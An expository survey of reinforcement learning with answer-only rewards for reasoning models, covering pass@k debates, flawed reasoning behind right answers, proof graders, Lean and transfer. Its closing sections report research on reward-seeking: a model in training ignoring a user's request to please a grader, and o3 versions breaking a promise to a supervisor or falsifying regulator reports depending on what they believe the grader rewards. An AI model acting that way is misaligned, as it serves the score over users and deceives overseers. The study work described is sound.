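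The result also shows that answer-only training can favor one strategy over another that earns the same reward. The direct route and the wandering one are rewarded equally, yet training selects the direct route. Ran-Milo and colleagues call this an implicit bias of the training process towards efficient reasoning, and in this case the bias is helpful.

Their proof gives some support to both views. The model learns a complete procedure that nobody demonstrated, but it does so by amplifying a slight initial ability. The need for easy examples fits the results of Zhang and colleagues, since in both cases the model learns from problems it sometimes solves. The proof relies on simplifications, such as restricting the model's output to points on the chains. Ran-Milo and colleagues report that experiments with Qwen-based models on mathematics agree with the theory, but the theorem doesn't cover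 such models.

### What DeepSeek's base models already knew

R1-Zero's use of words such as "wait" and "check" rose five- to sevenfold during training. This could reflect the discovery of a new strategy, but we would also expect it if training only strengthened an existing habit. In a run with 5.3 million answers, even a habit that appears in one answer in a thousand would occur about 5,000 times.

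The pretraining data make sharpening more plausible. Guo and colleagues write in their supplement that DeepSeek-V3-Base had learned from a great deal of mathematics and code, and so from "a significant volume of reasoning trace data". They say this enabled it to produce plausible candidate solutions, from which reinforcement learning could pick out and improve the good ones, which is close to what the sharpening view claims. Yue and colleagues also found reflective reasoning in a base model's correct answers to the hardest AIME questions, before any reinforcement learning.

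Some of those traces may have come from other AI models. Guo and colleagues trained the base model on ordinary web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text, but they noticed that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. The base model could therefore have picked up some of its reasoning habits indirectly from those answers.

Guo and colleagues applied answer-only training to Qwen2-Math-7B, which Alibaba released before OpenAI's o1, so its pretraining data couldn't have included o1's answers. The trained model scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for Alibaba's instruction-tuned version. Long reasoning can evidently develop without examples from an earlier reasoning model. But the base model could have learned checking and correcting from human writing, and the higher average score doesn't rule out that it could have solved the same problems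 with more attempts.

The small models DeepSeek tried first did not improve, even though one also had 7 billion parameters, so size can't be the whole explanation. What a model learned before reinforcement learning probably matters a great deal, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' experiments.

### Why longer training can help or hurt

*ProRL* attributes some of its success to longer training, but in the runs that Yue and colleagues studied, pass@256 fell as training went on. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH problems with eight attempts per problem. If one of the eight is right, the success rate is probably around one in eight, and pass@256 is already almost 100%. More training on that problem can barely raise its pass@256, but it can make the model's answers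 less varied and so reduce the model's chances of solving other problems.

Between the 5th and the 20th pass through the data, average pass@1 on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Longer training therefore helps or hurts depending on whether the model still has something to learn from the problems. *ProRL* used a much broader set of problems and kept dropping those the model always solved, which may be why its longer run did better.

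Chen and colleagues also found that some problems the base model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable early in training, though the model lost the ability to solve a larger number of others. When they trained only on problems where all eight of the model's attempts were wrong, pass@256 rose above the base model's on the harder tests. GRPO would produce no update from these attempts because it subtracts the group's average reward, so they gave each wrong answer a reward of −1 and skipped the subtraction. The model learned to avoid the wrong answers it had been giving, which left more probability for other answers.

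The full method builds on this idea. Its pass@256 on AIME 2025 was 63.3%, compared with 53.3% for the base model, a difference of three questions. On the other three tests, its pass@256 was within half a point of the base model's. These results are better evidence that the method avoids losses in pass@256 than that it finds new strategies. The method also gave up some single-attempt accuracy on most of the tests.

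Example solutions have more reliably widened the range of problems a model can solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Cai, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that ordinary answer-only training lowered the average pass@256 of five models by 0.5 points. The researchers also tested adding a little imitation before reinforcement learning. In each of three rounds, they picked 20 problems that the model could barely solve or couldn't solve, and a stronger model supplied worked solutions for it to imitate. This raised average pass@256 to 9.8 points above that of the starting models.

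Other comparisons found similar results. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on R1's solutions scored well above its base model at every number of attempts. Wu and colleagues trained two copies of a Qwen model on the same collection of problems, one by imitation and the other with an answer-only method. On Minerva, the answer-only model scored higher with one attempt (40.8% to 36.0%), but the imitation model scored much higher with 256 (66.9% to 55.2%).

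In these experiments, examples from a capable teacher broadened the range of problems a model could solve, while answer-only training narrowed it. This counts against the claim that examples narrow what a model can explore. Progress rewards, which depend on a trained grader, also broadened the range of solvable problems. None of these results explain how the first capable teacher learned its strategies.

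All this evidence comes from fairly small models. The largest that Yue and colleagues tested had 32 billion parameters, and the 2026 studies by Chen and colleagues and Cai and colleagues used models with 7 or 8 billion. These results can't show how many new strategies larger training runs find, and no comparable test appears to exist for the leading models of 2026. Most laboratories don't release the base models outsiders would need for such a test. But DeepSeek has released both R1-Zero, the model that inspired the claim, and its base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, so anyone with enough computing power could run the test on them.

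## Whether right answers come from sound reasoning

An answer check gives a right answer a reward of 1 whether the model derived it or guessed it. This hardly matters when people need only the answer, but it matters more when a person has to check the solution or when the problem asks for an argument instead of a number.

### When sound reasoning earns more

Answer-only training can still favour sound reasoning, because sound reasoning usually reaches the right answer more often. Suppose that 4 of 16 attempts at a problem reason soundly and 12 don't. Three of the sound attempts get the right answer, and the fourth runs out of tokens before answering. One unsound attempt gets the right answer by luck. GRPO gives each right answer +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so the sound attempts average +1.15 and the unsound ones −0.38. The lucky attempt also gets +1.73, but sound reasoning becomes more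 common over many groups.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) proves a theorem that rewarding only correct answers also encourages correct reasoning. It tests this with a stricter version of pass@k that counts an attempt as a success only if both the answer and the reasoning are right. Answer-only training raised this measure for every number of attempts up to 1,024. Base models may therefore be reaching some of the answers they seem to find after hundreds of attempts by luck, although Yue and colleagues found valid solutions to most of the problems they checked by hand.

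The argument fails when a shortcut gives the right answer as often as sound reasoning does. If 1 of the 4 sound attempts and 3 of the 12 unsound ones are right, both kinds have an average advantage of 0, so the reward does not favor either.

### Right answers with broken arguments

A model that remembers an answer from its pretraining can give it without sound reasoning. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a reward that checked only the final answer. They then sorted 131 faults in the reasoning behind its right answers into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was skipping a condition, such as dividing by x without checking that x isn't zero. In 21 cases, the model tested a few values and claimed a general rule. Another 21 were "miracle steps", in which the correct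 result appears without justification after a derivation that doesn't lead to it.

A miracle step is a more serious fault than a skipped condition because it suggests that the answer didn't come from the written reasoning. To test this, Mang and colleagues made the model answer immediately and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems where the model had produced miracle steps, compared with 63% of the problems with other faults. They think memorisation likely contributes, but the evidence is only a correlation.

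They then replaced the answer check with a learned grader. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a marking scheme for each training problem, and a small model learned to score whole solutions against the scheme from 0 to 10. The table shows the results on AIME 2024 with 1,024 attempts per problem:

| Reward used in training | Problems with a right answer (%) | Problems with a right answer and sound reasoning (%) |
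|---|---|---|
| Answer check | 57.9 | 26.7 |
| Marking scheme | 83.9 | 62.6 |

The first model's 57.9% is weak evidence of its ability, since blind guessing would solve about 64% of AIME problems in that many attempts. The marking scheme more than doubled the score in the right-hand column, which is more informative. It also cut miracle steps from 175 to 50. Slips that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed solutions.

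Gemini also graded whether the reasoning was sound. Human checks found no sign that it favoured the model trained on Gemini's marking schemes, but the experiment can't separate the benefit of having a scheme from the benefit of information from Gemini. It does show that a learned reward can improve soundness without reducing the number of right answers, at least in a small model.

Larger models make such errors too, at very different rates. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025), former olympiad contestants and national selection finalists judged more than 5,000 proofs by leading models of the time. On contest problems with a final answer, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o4-mini and o3 were about equally accurate. Requiring a valid proof as well lowered Gemini's score by 8% and o3's by almost 30%, to 59.5%. The models differ in too many ways to attribute this gap to the reward,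 but the result shows that final-answer accuracy is a poor measure of sound reasoning. Uesato and colleagues' trace error of about one in five, on much easier problems, is consistent with this.

### Reasoning that the answer doesn't depend on

A chain of thought may contain no mistakes and still have little effect on the answer. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2026) defines two measures to detect this.

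Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how much the model's answer depends on its reasoning. Yu and colleagues cut the reasoning off after the first k of its T tokens, force the model to answer, and record the probability pₖ that it assigns to the answer it originally gave. Then

CIR = (1/T) × [JS(p₁, p_T) + JS(p₂, p_T) + … + JS(p_T, p_T)],

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. Suppose the probability is 10% through the first half of the reasoning and 90% through the second. With logarithms to base 2, the divergence is 0.53 in the first half and 0 in the second, so CIR is about 0.27. If the model is already 90% sure before it starts reasoning and stays that sure, CIR is 0.

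Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) measures whether a reader could get the answer from the reasoning alone. Yu and colleagues delete the answer wherever it appears in the reasoning, then ask another model, GPT-4o mini, to work it out twice, once with the original question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two results agree and 0 if they don't.

Neither measure tests whether the reasoning is correct, since a false step can both determine the answer and lead a reader to it. SR may also penalise good reasoning that refers to the question without restating it. Low scores on both are still a bad sign, because they mean the text neither affects the answer nor explains it.

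Yu and colleagues ran their main experiment on Qwen2.5-3B, a 3-billion-parameter model that could follow instructions but had no earlier training of this kind. They trained it separately on each of 40 tasks from ReasoningGym, a collection of puzzles and exercises that includes geometry, ciphers and small sudokus. Each run used GRPO, 20,000 examples and a limit of 1,024 tokens of reasoning. A rule scored only the answer, sometimes with partial credit. CIR fell on 19 of the 40 tasks and ended below 0.1 on 18. SR fell on 17. In a similar run with a Llama model on a number puzzle called futoshiki, the reasoning shrank to the words "reasoning process here", copied from the instructions.

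Yu and colleagues also trained models to answer without reasoning. On tasks where both CIR and SR had ended below 0.15, the models that reasoned scored about five points lower on average than those that answered directly. On tasks where either measure had ended high, the models that reasoned scored 18 points higher. Rewarding only the final answer therefore tended to preserve reasoning where the model gained from it. On the hardest MATH problems, CIR rose from 0.23 to 0.51 and SR from 0.23 to 0.42, while accuracy rose from 11% to 56%.

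Yu and colleagues suggest that the measures improve reliably only when accuracy rises by more than 50 points, but the MATH gain was 45 points, so this threshold is at best a rough guide. Their 7-billion-parameter model also ended with higher SR on more tasks than the 3-billion-parameter one. Results from small models and short puzzles are weak evidence that large reasoning models' answers don't depend on their written reasoning.

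### Two remedies

The first remedy is a little imitation before reinforcement learning. Yu and colleagues chose eight tasks where both measures had ended near zero, and fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, leaving out the final answers. They then ran the same answer-only training as before, which ended with these approximate scores:

| Worked examples | CIR | SR |
|---|---|---|
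| None | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.50 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy levelled off at about 30% without examples and reached roughly 50% to 63% with the larger sets. So reasoning could have helped on these tasks, but with answer-only training the model learned to answer directly and didn't learn a useful way to reason. A few dozen examples were enough to change that, which is hard to reconcile with the view that examples mainly limit a model.

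The second remedy needs no examples. Yu and colleagues added either measure to the ordinary reward:

reward = score for the answer + α × SR, or score for the answer + β × CIR.

With α or β set to 1, adding either measure to the reward raised both measures and left final accuracy about the same. SR also rose under a stricter test that removed paraphrases of the question from the reasoning. The added reward didn't reliably help on tasks where the model almost never succeeded, because the reward contains no information about how to solve them. More generally, rewarding or penalising the content of a chain of thought risks making it a less reliable record of how the model reached its answer.

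### Grading proofs in ordinary language

Checking the final answer is useless for mathematical proofs because the problem already states the conclusion. A program that compared only last lines would accept a nonsensical proof as readily as a correct one, so a grader has to evaluate the argument itself.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* describes the main large-scale case of a learned reward working for reasoning, as of its release in November 2025. DeepSeek collected 17,503 proof problems from contests, sampled proofs from one of its models, and had mathematicians score some of them. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound one with small errors or omissions got 0.5, and a fundamentally flawed one got 0. Training then had three parts:

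1. **A proof grader.** It writes a critique and a score, and its reward is 1 minus the distance between its score and the expert's.
2. **A check on the grader.** A grader can earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score for invented reasons. A second grader, trained on expert ratings of critiques, judges whether the faults are real and justify the score. DeepSeek multiplied the first grader's reward by this judgement.
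3. **A prover.** It writes a proof followed by a critique and score of its own work. The trained grader supplies the reward for both.

Leaving aside a requirement about format, the prover's reward is

R = 0.76 × (proof score) + 0.24 × (accuracy of its own score) × (quality of its critique).

The accuracy term is again 1 minus the distance between two scores, here the prover's and the grader's. If the critique gets full marks for quality, the possible rewards include these:

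| Grader's score for the proof | Prover's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

A prover that fails gets a higher reward for admitting it than for claiming success. The models of 2025 needed this incentive. Among more than 1,700 incorrect proofs, Dekoninck and colleagues found only 114 in which the model admitted that it couldn't solve the problem, and all but five of those came from o3. Most of the models they tested were also worse at judging their own proofs than other models' proofs.

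DeepSeek kept retraining the grader on proofs from the improving prover. In the last two rounds, it replaced human labels with automatic ones. It sampled many critiques of each proof and had the second grader check the faults listed in them. A proof got the lowest score given by enough confirmed critiques, or a 1 if no faults were confirmed. The grader could therefore keep up with the prover, as PRIME's does.

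The finished model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a gold-medal result. On the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate contest, it scored 118 out of 120, and the best human score was 90. Mathematicians graded these proofs, so the scores don't depend on DeepSeek's own grader. Reaching these scores took a great deal of computation after training. For each problem, the system started with 64 proofs and 64 critiques of each, then revised the best proofs for up to 16 rounds.

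These results are hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's earlier statement that learned process rewards inevitably lead to hacking, unless the expert labels, the second grader and the constant retraining explain the difference. The grader gives one score to a whole proof, so its success isn't evidence for rewarding each step. DeepSeek reports no run without the second grader's feedback on the prover, so it's unclear how much each part contributed.

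Learned proof graders still make mistakes. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025) found that its grader scored 10.8% of solutions more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. The grader tended to give credit for polished structure and technical vocabulary and to treat fatal gaps as small omissions, much as step graders give high scores to plausible mistakes.

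A common defence is to grade each proof several times. *AdvancedMathBench* (2026) accepts a proof only if it passes all eight independent gradings. If each grading missed a flaw 40% of the time, all eight would miss it less than 0.1% of the time. But if each grading wrongly rejected a valid proof 5% of the time, only 66% of valid proofs would pass. The first figure holds only if the gradings fail independently, and repetition won't reveal a flaw the grader can't recognise.

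### Proof checkers

A proof assistant such as Lean removes most of this uncertainty. Lean accepts a proof only if every step is valid, and *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) bases the reward on whether Lean accepts the whole proof. This is a binary outcome reward, like an answer check, but a model can't earn it with an invalid proof, so trace error is zero by construction. The guarantee doesn't cover any informal reasoning that the model writes before the formal proof. It also applies only to the theorem as translated into Lean, and the translation may be wrong. ByteDance's *Seed-Prover 1.5* (2025) reports significant translation errors in one benchmark and removes several wrongly translated problems from another test.

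Seed-Prover 1.5 learned from a reward of 1 for a verified proof and −1 for anything else. Over more than 1,000 training steps, its success rate on the training problems rose from about 50% to nearly 90%. Unlike R1-Zero's, its average attempt became shorter, falling from about 28,000 tokens to 17,000.

The prover alone solved 359 of the 660 problems in PutnamBench, a collection of past Putnam problems. The full system solved 88% of them, and 11 of the 12 problems on the 2025 Putnam within nine hours. It adds a second model that outlines a proof by dividing the theorem into smaller lemmas. That model's reward was 1 if Lean accepted the outline, the outline had at least three lemmas, and a language model rated its quality at 0.7 or higher. Otherwise the reward was −1. A learned judge therefore helped train the outlining model, but Lean alone checked whether the finished proof was correct.

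Until recently, AI systems were much worse at formal proofs than at ordinary-language ones. Dekoninck and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote valid ordinary-language proofs for about 83% of a PutnamBench sample, while the best formal model in their main comparison solved less than 19% of the benchmark. Seed-Prover 1.5 closed that gap by December 2025, though it used far more computation per problem than a single Gemini attempt. Both approaches had also reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 IMO. According to *Aristotle* (2025), the system it describes and an earlier Seed-Prover were trained on Lean's feedback and wrote formal proofs, while Google DeepMind and OpenAI submitted ordinary-language solutions to human judges.

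Lean can also mark each step of a proof, but the extra benefit so far looks small. Kim and Yun trained one 7-billion-parameter prover using both step marks and the verdict on the whole proof. Its score on the MiniF2F benchmark, with 64 attempts per problem, rose from 56.7% before this training to 59.2%, while its ProofNet score stayed at about 19%. The MiniF2F gain isn't due entirely to the step marks, because the training also used the whole-proof verdict.

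### Readable reasoning

Sound reasoning is of limited use to a reader who can't follow it. Guo and colleagues suggest that R1-Zero may mix English and Chinese because its base model learned mostly from text in those two languages. A reward that checks only the final answer doesn't penalize this mixing.

When training R1, DeepSeek added a language-consistency reward, which *DeepSeek-R1* defines as

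R_language = (words in the target language) / (all words in the chain of thought).

Guo and colleagues tested the language-consistency reward on a 7-billion-parameter model that had learned from R1's solutions and also mixed languages. The model's language consistency gradually declined during training without the reward and stayed stable with it. With the reward, AIME accuracy was about the same, and the score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, was slightly lower. DeepSeek accepted the loss because people prefer reasoning they can read. The test didn't involve R1-Zero, so the loss could differ for a larger model trained without example solutions.

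The reward reduced language mixing but did not eliminate it. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) still found mixing in R1's reasoning, and questions whether developers should try to remove it. Restricting a model's reasoning to Latin or Chinese script significantly improved its results on questions in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese. For people asking questions in those languages, requiring the model to reason in the language of the question could make its reasoning easier to read but its answers less accurate.

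## Whether the results carry over to other tasks

Researchers have compared rewards for reasoning mostly on mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. Most requests to language models have no answer key. Training on checkable problems may still help with these requests if the skills transfer, and developers can also look for rewards that don't need an answer key. Either way, the habits a model learns in training, including unintended ones, carry over to all its other tasks.

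### Skills learned from checkable problems

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) changed the rules of two tasks after training. In a card game, the model had to combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, and as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In a street-navigation task, the model learned to give compass directions such as "northeast", then had to use directions such as "left" and "slightly right".

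They started with Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that can read images, and fine-tuned it on examples. They then compared further fine-tuning with reinforcement learning from an outcome reward:

| Task under the new rules | Before (%) | After reinforcement learning (%) | After more SFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
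| Navigation, images | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

The card-game figures are the share of games solved, and the navigation figures are the share of steps chosen correctly. Reinforcement learning improved every score, but it added only about three points in the card game, where the model still failed at least 85% of games. Most of the difference between reinforcement learning and SFT comes from the sharp drop in scores after more SFT. A model trained heavily on compass directions may keep giving them, although they are always wrong under the new rules.

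The reinforcement learning also had an advantage that a plain answer check doesn't provide. After each attempt, the checker returned a message as well as a reward, and the model could see all its earlier attempts when revising its answer. Allowing more revisions improved transfer. The examples were still necessary, since Chu and colleagues found that reinforcement learning worked only after SFT had stabilised the format of the model's answers.

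A change of rules is a fairly mild test of transfer. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) audited more than 20 publicly available reasoning models to see whether training on mathematics helps with unrelated tasks. Most of the models that did well in mathematics failed to transfer their gains. Models trained with reinforcement learning transferred more than those trained with SFT, but the two groups also differed in their training data and in many other ways.

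They therefore ran a controlled comparison, starting from Qwen3-14B-Base and using only maths problems. One copy of the model learned through GRPO, with a reward for right answers. Two others imitated a larger Qwen model's right solutions to the same problems, one with long reasoning and one without. Each column below is an average over four tests:

| Training | Maths (%) | Other reasoning (%) | Non-reasoning (%) |
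|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 30.2 | 45.7 |
| SFT on long reasoning | 49.8 | 45.3 | 21.1 |
| SFT on short solutions | 32.2 | 44.1 | 29.0 |
| Reinforcement learning | 53.8 | 51.0 | 53.2 |

(The paper prints 60.0 for reinforcement learning on the other reasoning tests, but the four individual scores average 51.0.)

Much of the apparent transfer to other reasoning comes from ACPBench, a planning test on which the base model scored only 10.7%. All three trained models scored between 65% and 70%, so the base model probably struggled mainly with how to answer. Without ACPBench, the base model averaged 36.6% on other reasoning. SFT on long reasoning barely improved this, to 37.5%, while reinforcement learning brought the average to 46.2%.

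The evidence for transfer beyond reasoning is weaker. Huan and colleagues measure it with a Transferability Index,

TI = 100 × (average relative gain on other tasks) / (average relative gain in maths).

The same increase in points gives a larger relative gain when the starting score is low. The model trained with reinforcement learning has an index of 29.3 on the non-reasoning tests, but nearly nine-tenths of that comes from CoQA, a conversational question-answering test. Its score there rose from 10.0% to 28.2%. Without CoQA, the index would be about 5. Mathematical training did little harm to the model's other abilities, but it didn't improve them much either.

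SFT's losses may also be partly due to format. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise invented information, and random yes-or-no answers would be right about half the time. The model that had imitated long reasoning scored 2.3%, probably because it had stopped answering in a form that the test could mark. That is inconvenient for users, but it doesn't mean that the model had lost the knowledge.

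Huan and colleagues think reinforcement learning transfers better than SFT because it changes the model less. Token probabilities stayed much closer to the base model's after reinforcement learning than after SFT. The paper's measure of changes in the model's internal representations supports this explanation less well. On non-reasoning tasks, the average shift was similar after reinforcement learning (36.9) and after SFT on long reasoning (38.2), although the test scores were 53.2% and 21.1%, respectively.

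One would expect reinforcement learning to change a model less than imitation does, because it trains the model on text the model wrote itself. Imitation pushes the model towards text it might rarely have written. The choice of examples also seems to matter. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images and text, proposes filtering the examples to close the gap in generalization between the two methods.

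These studies compare reinforcement learning with imitation, so they do not show which reward is better, although people sometimes cite them in favour of binary rewards. A policy trained with a learned reward also learns from its own text, so it should have much of the same advantage. To compare the rewards, a researcher would have to train copies of one base model on the same maths problems, using an answer check for some copies and a learned grader for others, and then test them all on unrelated tasks. The process reward model of Lightman and colleagues kept its lead on science exams, but they used it only to rank answers.

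### Where no program can mark the answer

R1-Zero, which learned from checkable questions alone, was poor at following instructions and at general writing. Guo and colleagues report these scores for R1-Zero, the three intermediate models and the final R1:

| Test | R1-Zero | Dev1 | Dev2 | Dev3 | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IF-Eval, following instructions (%) | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
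| AlpacaEval 2.0, general responses (% of comparisons won) | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

Dev1, trained on a few thousand conversational examples, scored far higher than R1-Zero on both tests. Reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, which turned Dev1 into Dev2, raised the AlpacaEval score by less than six points and left the score on the other test almost unchanged. The AlpacaEval score rose most in R1's final round of training, which included the learned preference rewards. That round also included other tasks and rewards, so the preference rewards may explain only part of the gain. AlpacaEval also uses a language model as the judge, and some of the gain may reflect preferences that the judge shares with DeepSeek's grader.

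The low instruction-following score needs a different explanation, because a program can check whether a response follows IF-Eval's instructions, such as a minimum number of words. A rule could have supplied the reward, but R1-Zero's training questions didn't include this kind of task. The score is evidence that training on mathematics and code alone doesn't teach the skill, but an answer check might still teach it if the training included such tasks.

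The effect of SFT also depends on what the examples contain. SFT on maths solutions lowered the IF-Eval score of Huan and colleagues' model from 69.2% to about 42%, whereas training on conversational examples gave DeepSeek a model that followed instructions much better than R1-Zero.

#### Comparing with a reference answer

Su and colleagues had a language model judge responses against reference answers, including for college-level questions in subjects such as medicine and economics. They used its judgment either as a binary reward of 1 or 0 or as a soft score based on the judge's confidence that the answer is right. The soft scores worked better as the amount of training data grew.

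This makes sense if the judge often assigns intermediate probabilities. Suppose it gives one answer a 55% chance of matching the reference and another a 99% chance. A binary reward would score both the same, while a soft score would keep the difference in confidence. As with any learned score, though, GRPO can magnify small differences in confidence between correct answers.

#### Scoring against a list of criteria

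A medical question may have no single reference answer but still have things that a good response should mention. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues (2025) turned such points into a reward. Each question gets a list of weighted criteria, called a rubric, and a language model judges whether the response meets each one. In the simplest version, the reward is

R = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

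where cⱼ is 1 if the response meets criterion j and 0 if it doesn't, and wⱼ is the criterion's weight.

A rubric for a question about chest pain might give 5 points for advising the person to seek urgent care, 3 for asking about shortness of breath and 2 for using plain language. A response that advises urgent care and uses plain language, but doesn't ask about shortness of breath, would score 7 out of 10. It would still score 7 if it also warned about a dangerous drug interaction that the rubric's author forgot.

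Gunjal and colleagues found that rubrics worked better than having a judge rate each response on a numerical scale, with a relative improvement of up to about 30% on HealthBench, a test of medical conversations. A rubric imposes someone's view of a good response, but the view is written down, so other people can read it and object to it more easily than to a preference stored in a reward model's parameters. The judge that applies the rubric can still make the usual mistakes of a learned grader.

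Rubrics don't remove the problem of tied scores either. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) describes training a model to write web page code and scoring its attempts against fixed rubrics. After SFT, the developers selected 3,626 of 55,000 requests for reinforcement learning, looking for ones that were still hard for the model but on which its attempts earned different scores.

#### When partial credit is too generous

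Partial credit can also teach a model to settle for part of the answer. *TRACE* (2026) describes training agents to explore data and identify the slice responsible for an effect. The slice may depend on one dimension, such as a region, or on two together, such as a region and a product. One reward gave graded credit for partly correct findings, and another added a binary term for getting everything right. The figures are the share of test cases in which the agent's finding was completely correct:

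| Training | All cases | One dimension | Two dimensions | No signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, then graded reward | 0.596 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.64 |
| SFT, then graded reward with binary term | 0.757 | 0.92 | 0.27 | 0.49 |
| No SFT, graded reward with binary term | 0.434 | 0.51 | 0.03 | 0.28 |

With graded credit alone, the agent never fully solved a two-dimensional case, presumably because it could earn a decent reward by finding one dimension and stopping there. The binary term made finding both worth the extra effort, which is a good reason to keep a binary reward where a program can compute one.

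But the agent got worse at cases with no signal. The binary term may have encouraged it to name a cause when it should have said there was none, although the figures don't show what kind of mistakes it made. Training from the base model worked much worse than training that started with examples, even with the same reward.

#### The gap between checkable and open-ended work

Judges and rubrics extend reinforcement learning to questions where someone can say in advance what a good answer contains, but often no one can do that for a research project or a business plan. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified results and its performance on open-ended ones. They had leading AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the agents' papers.

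We would expect this pattern if training on checkable answers improves models mostly on similar tasks. It doesn't establish that the reward is the cause, because open-ended tasks also tend to be longer and messier, and progress on them is harder to measure. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their tests as models improve. A narrowing gap would suggest either that skills transfer better than they did in the smaller studies or that developers have found better rewards for open-ended work.

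### Habits that transfer

A binary reward can teach a model a habit that does more harm on other tasks than on the training task. Damani and colleagues found that training with a binary reward worsened calibration on six unfamiliar datasets, while a reward that also scored the model's stated confidence did much better. Theirs is one of the few direct comparisons of two rewards on unfamiliar tasks.

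Other habits are harder to notice because they produce the right behaviour throughout training. In a well-known example, researchers rewarded a game-playing agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right whether or not the coin was there, because going right and getting the coin had earned the same reward during training.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied a similar ambiguity in language models. A model that aims to solve the user's problem will usually act like one that aims for a high score, as long as the grader rewards good solutions. They call the second tendency reward-seeking, and define it by whether the model's behaviour changes with its beliefs about what the grader rewards. It differs from reward hacking because a reward-seeker may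 behave well if it believes the grader rewards good behaviour, and a model can learn a particular hack without considering graders.

In one example, a user asked a late version of a model in training for a random odd number. A stray block of text in the prompt indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should ignore the user's request and answered 4.

#### Changing what a model believes about its grader

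Models may not treat a claim about the grader in a prompt as true, and their output doesn't always include the reasons for their behavior. Højmark and colleagues therefore changed the model's beliefs by fine-tuning it on synthetic news articles, academic papers and textbooks that presented an invented fact as true.

They made two copies of each model. For one, the documents implied that graders reward list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in Python, while users prefer ordinary loops. For the other, the documents implied the reverse. The measure is

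grader gap = (rate of comprehensions when the grader wants them and users don't) − (rate of comprehensions when users want them and the grader doesn't).

Suppose the first copy uses comprehensions 70% of the time and the second 30%. The gap is +40 points, so the model's choices follow the grader's preference. The gap would be negative if they followed the users' preference, and zero if they followed neither, even if the model used comprehensions often. Because both sets of documents discuss comprehensions, using two copies also helps rule out the possibility that the documents merely made comprehensions more salient.

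Højmark and colleagues applied the method to several versions of OpenAI's o3 from a single reinforcement learning run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. The grader gap tended to grow from early to late versions, whether the opposing party was the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European regulation. In comparisons that didn't involve the grader, the gaps stayed small and changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more obedient to everyone.

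They also tested honesty. In one scenario, the model had to promise a supervisor that it wouldn't use a restricted tool, but it needed the tool to finish the task. The late version's willingness to keep its promise depended heavily on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty or completion. This belief affected the early version much less. A second test, in which the model faced pressure to falsify reports for a regulator, gave a similar result. Good behaviour on such a test might therefore disappear once the model believes that nobody is grading it or that the grader rewards something else.

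#### How far to trust the measurement

The method passed some sensible checks. Højmark and colleagues trained three models, one to please the user, one the grader and one OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each model favoured the party it was trained to please. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had separately trained an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to hack its rewards. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the original. The gap changed much less in a second model, which Redwood considered a weaker case of reward hacking.

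The main result, on o3, still comes from one training run at one company, and a first attempt to reproduce it on an open model failed. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) used the method to compare released versions of Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and found no increase in reward-seeking. This counts against the idea that any training with checkable rewards produces reward-seeking, but it doesn't refute the o3 result, because the models and their training differ in many ways.

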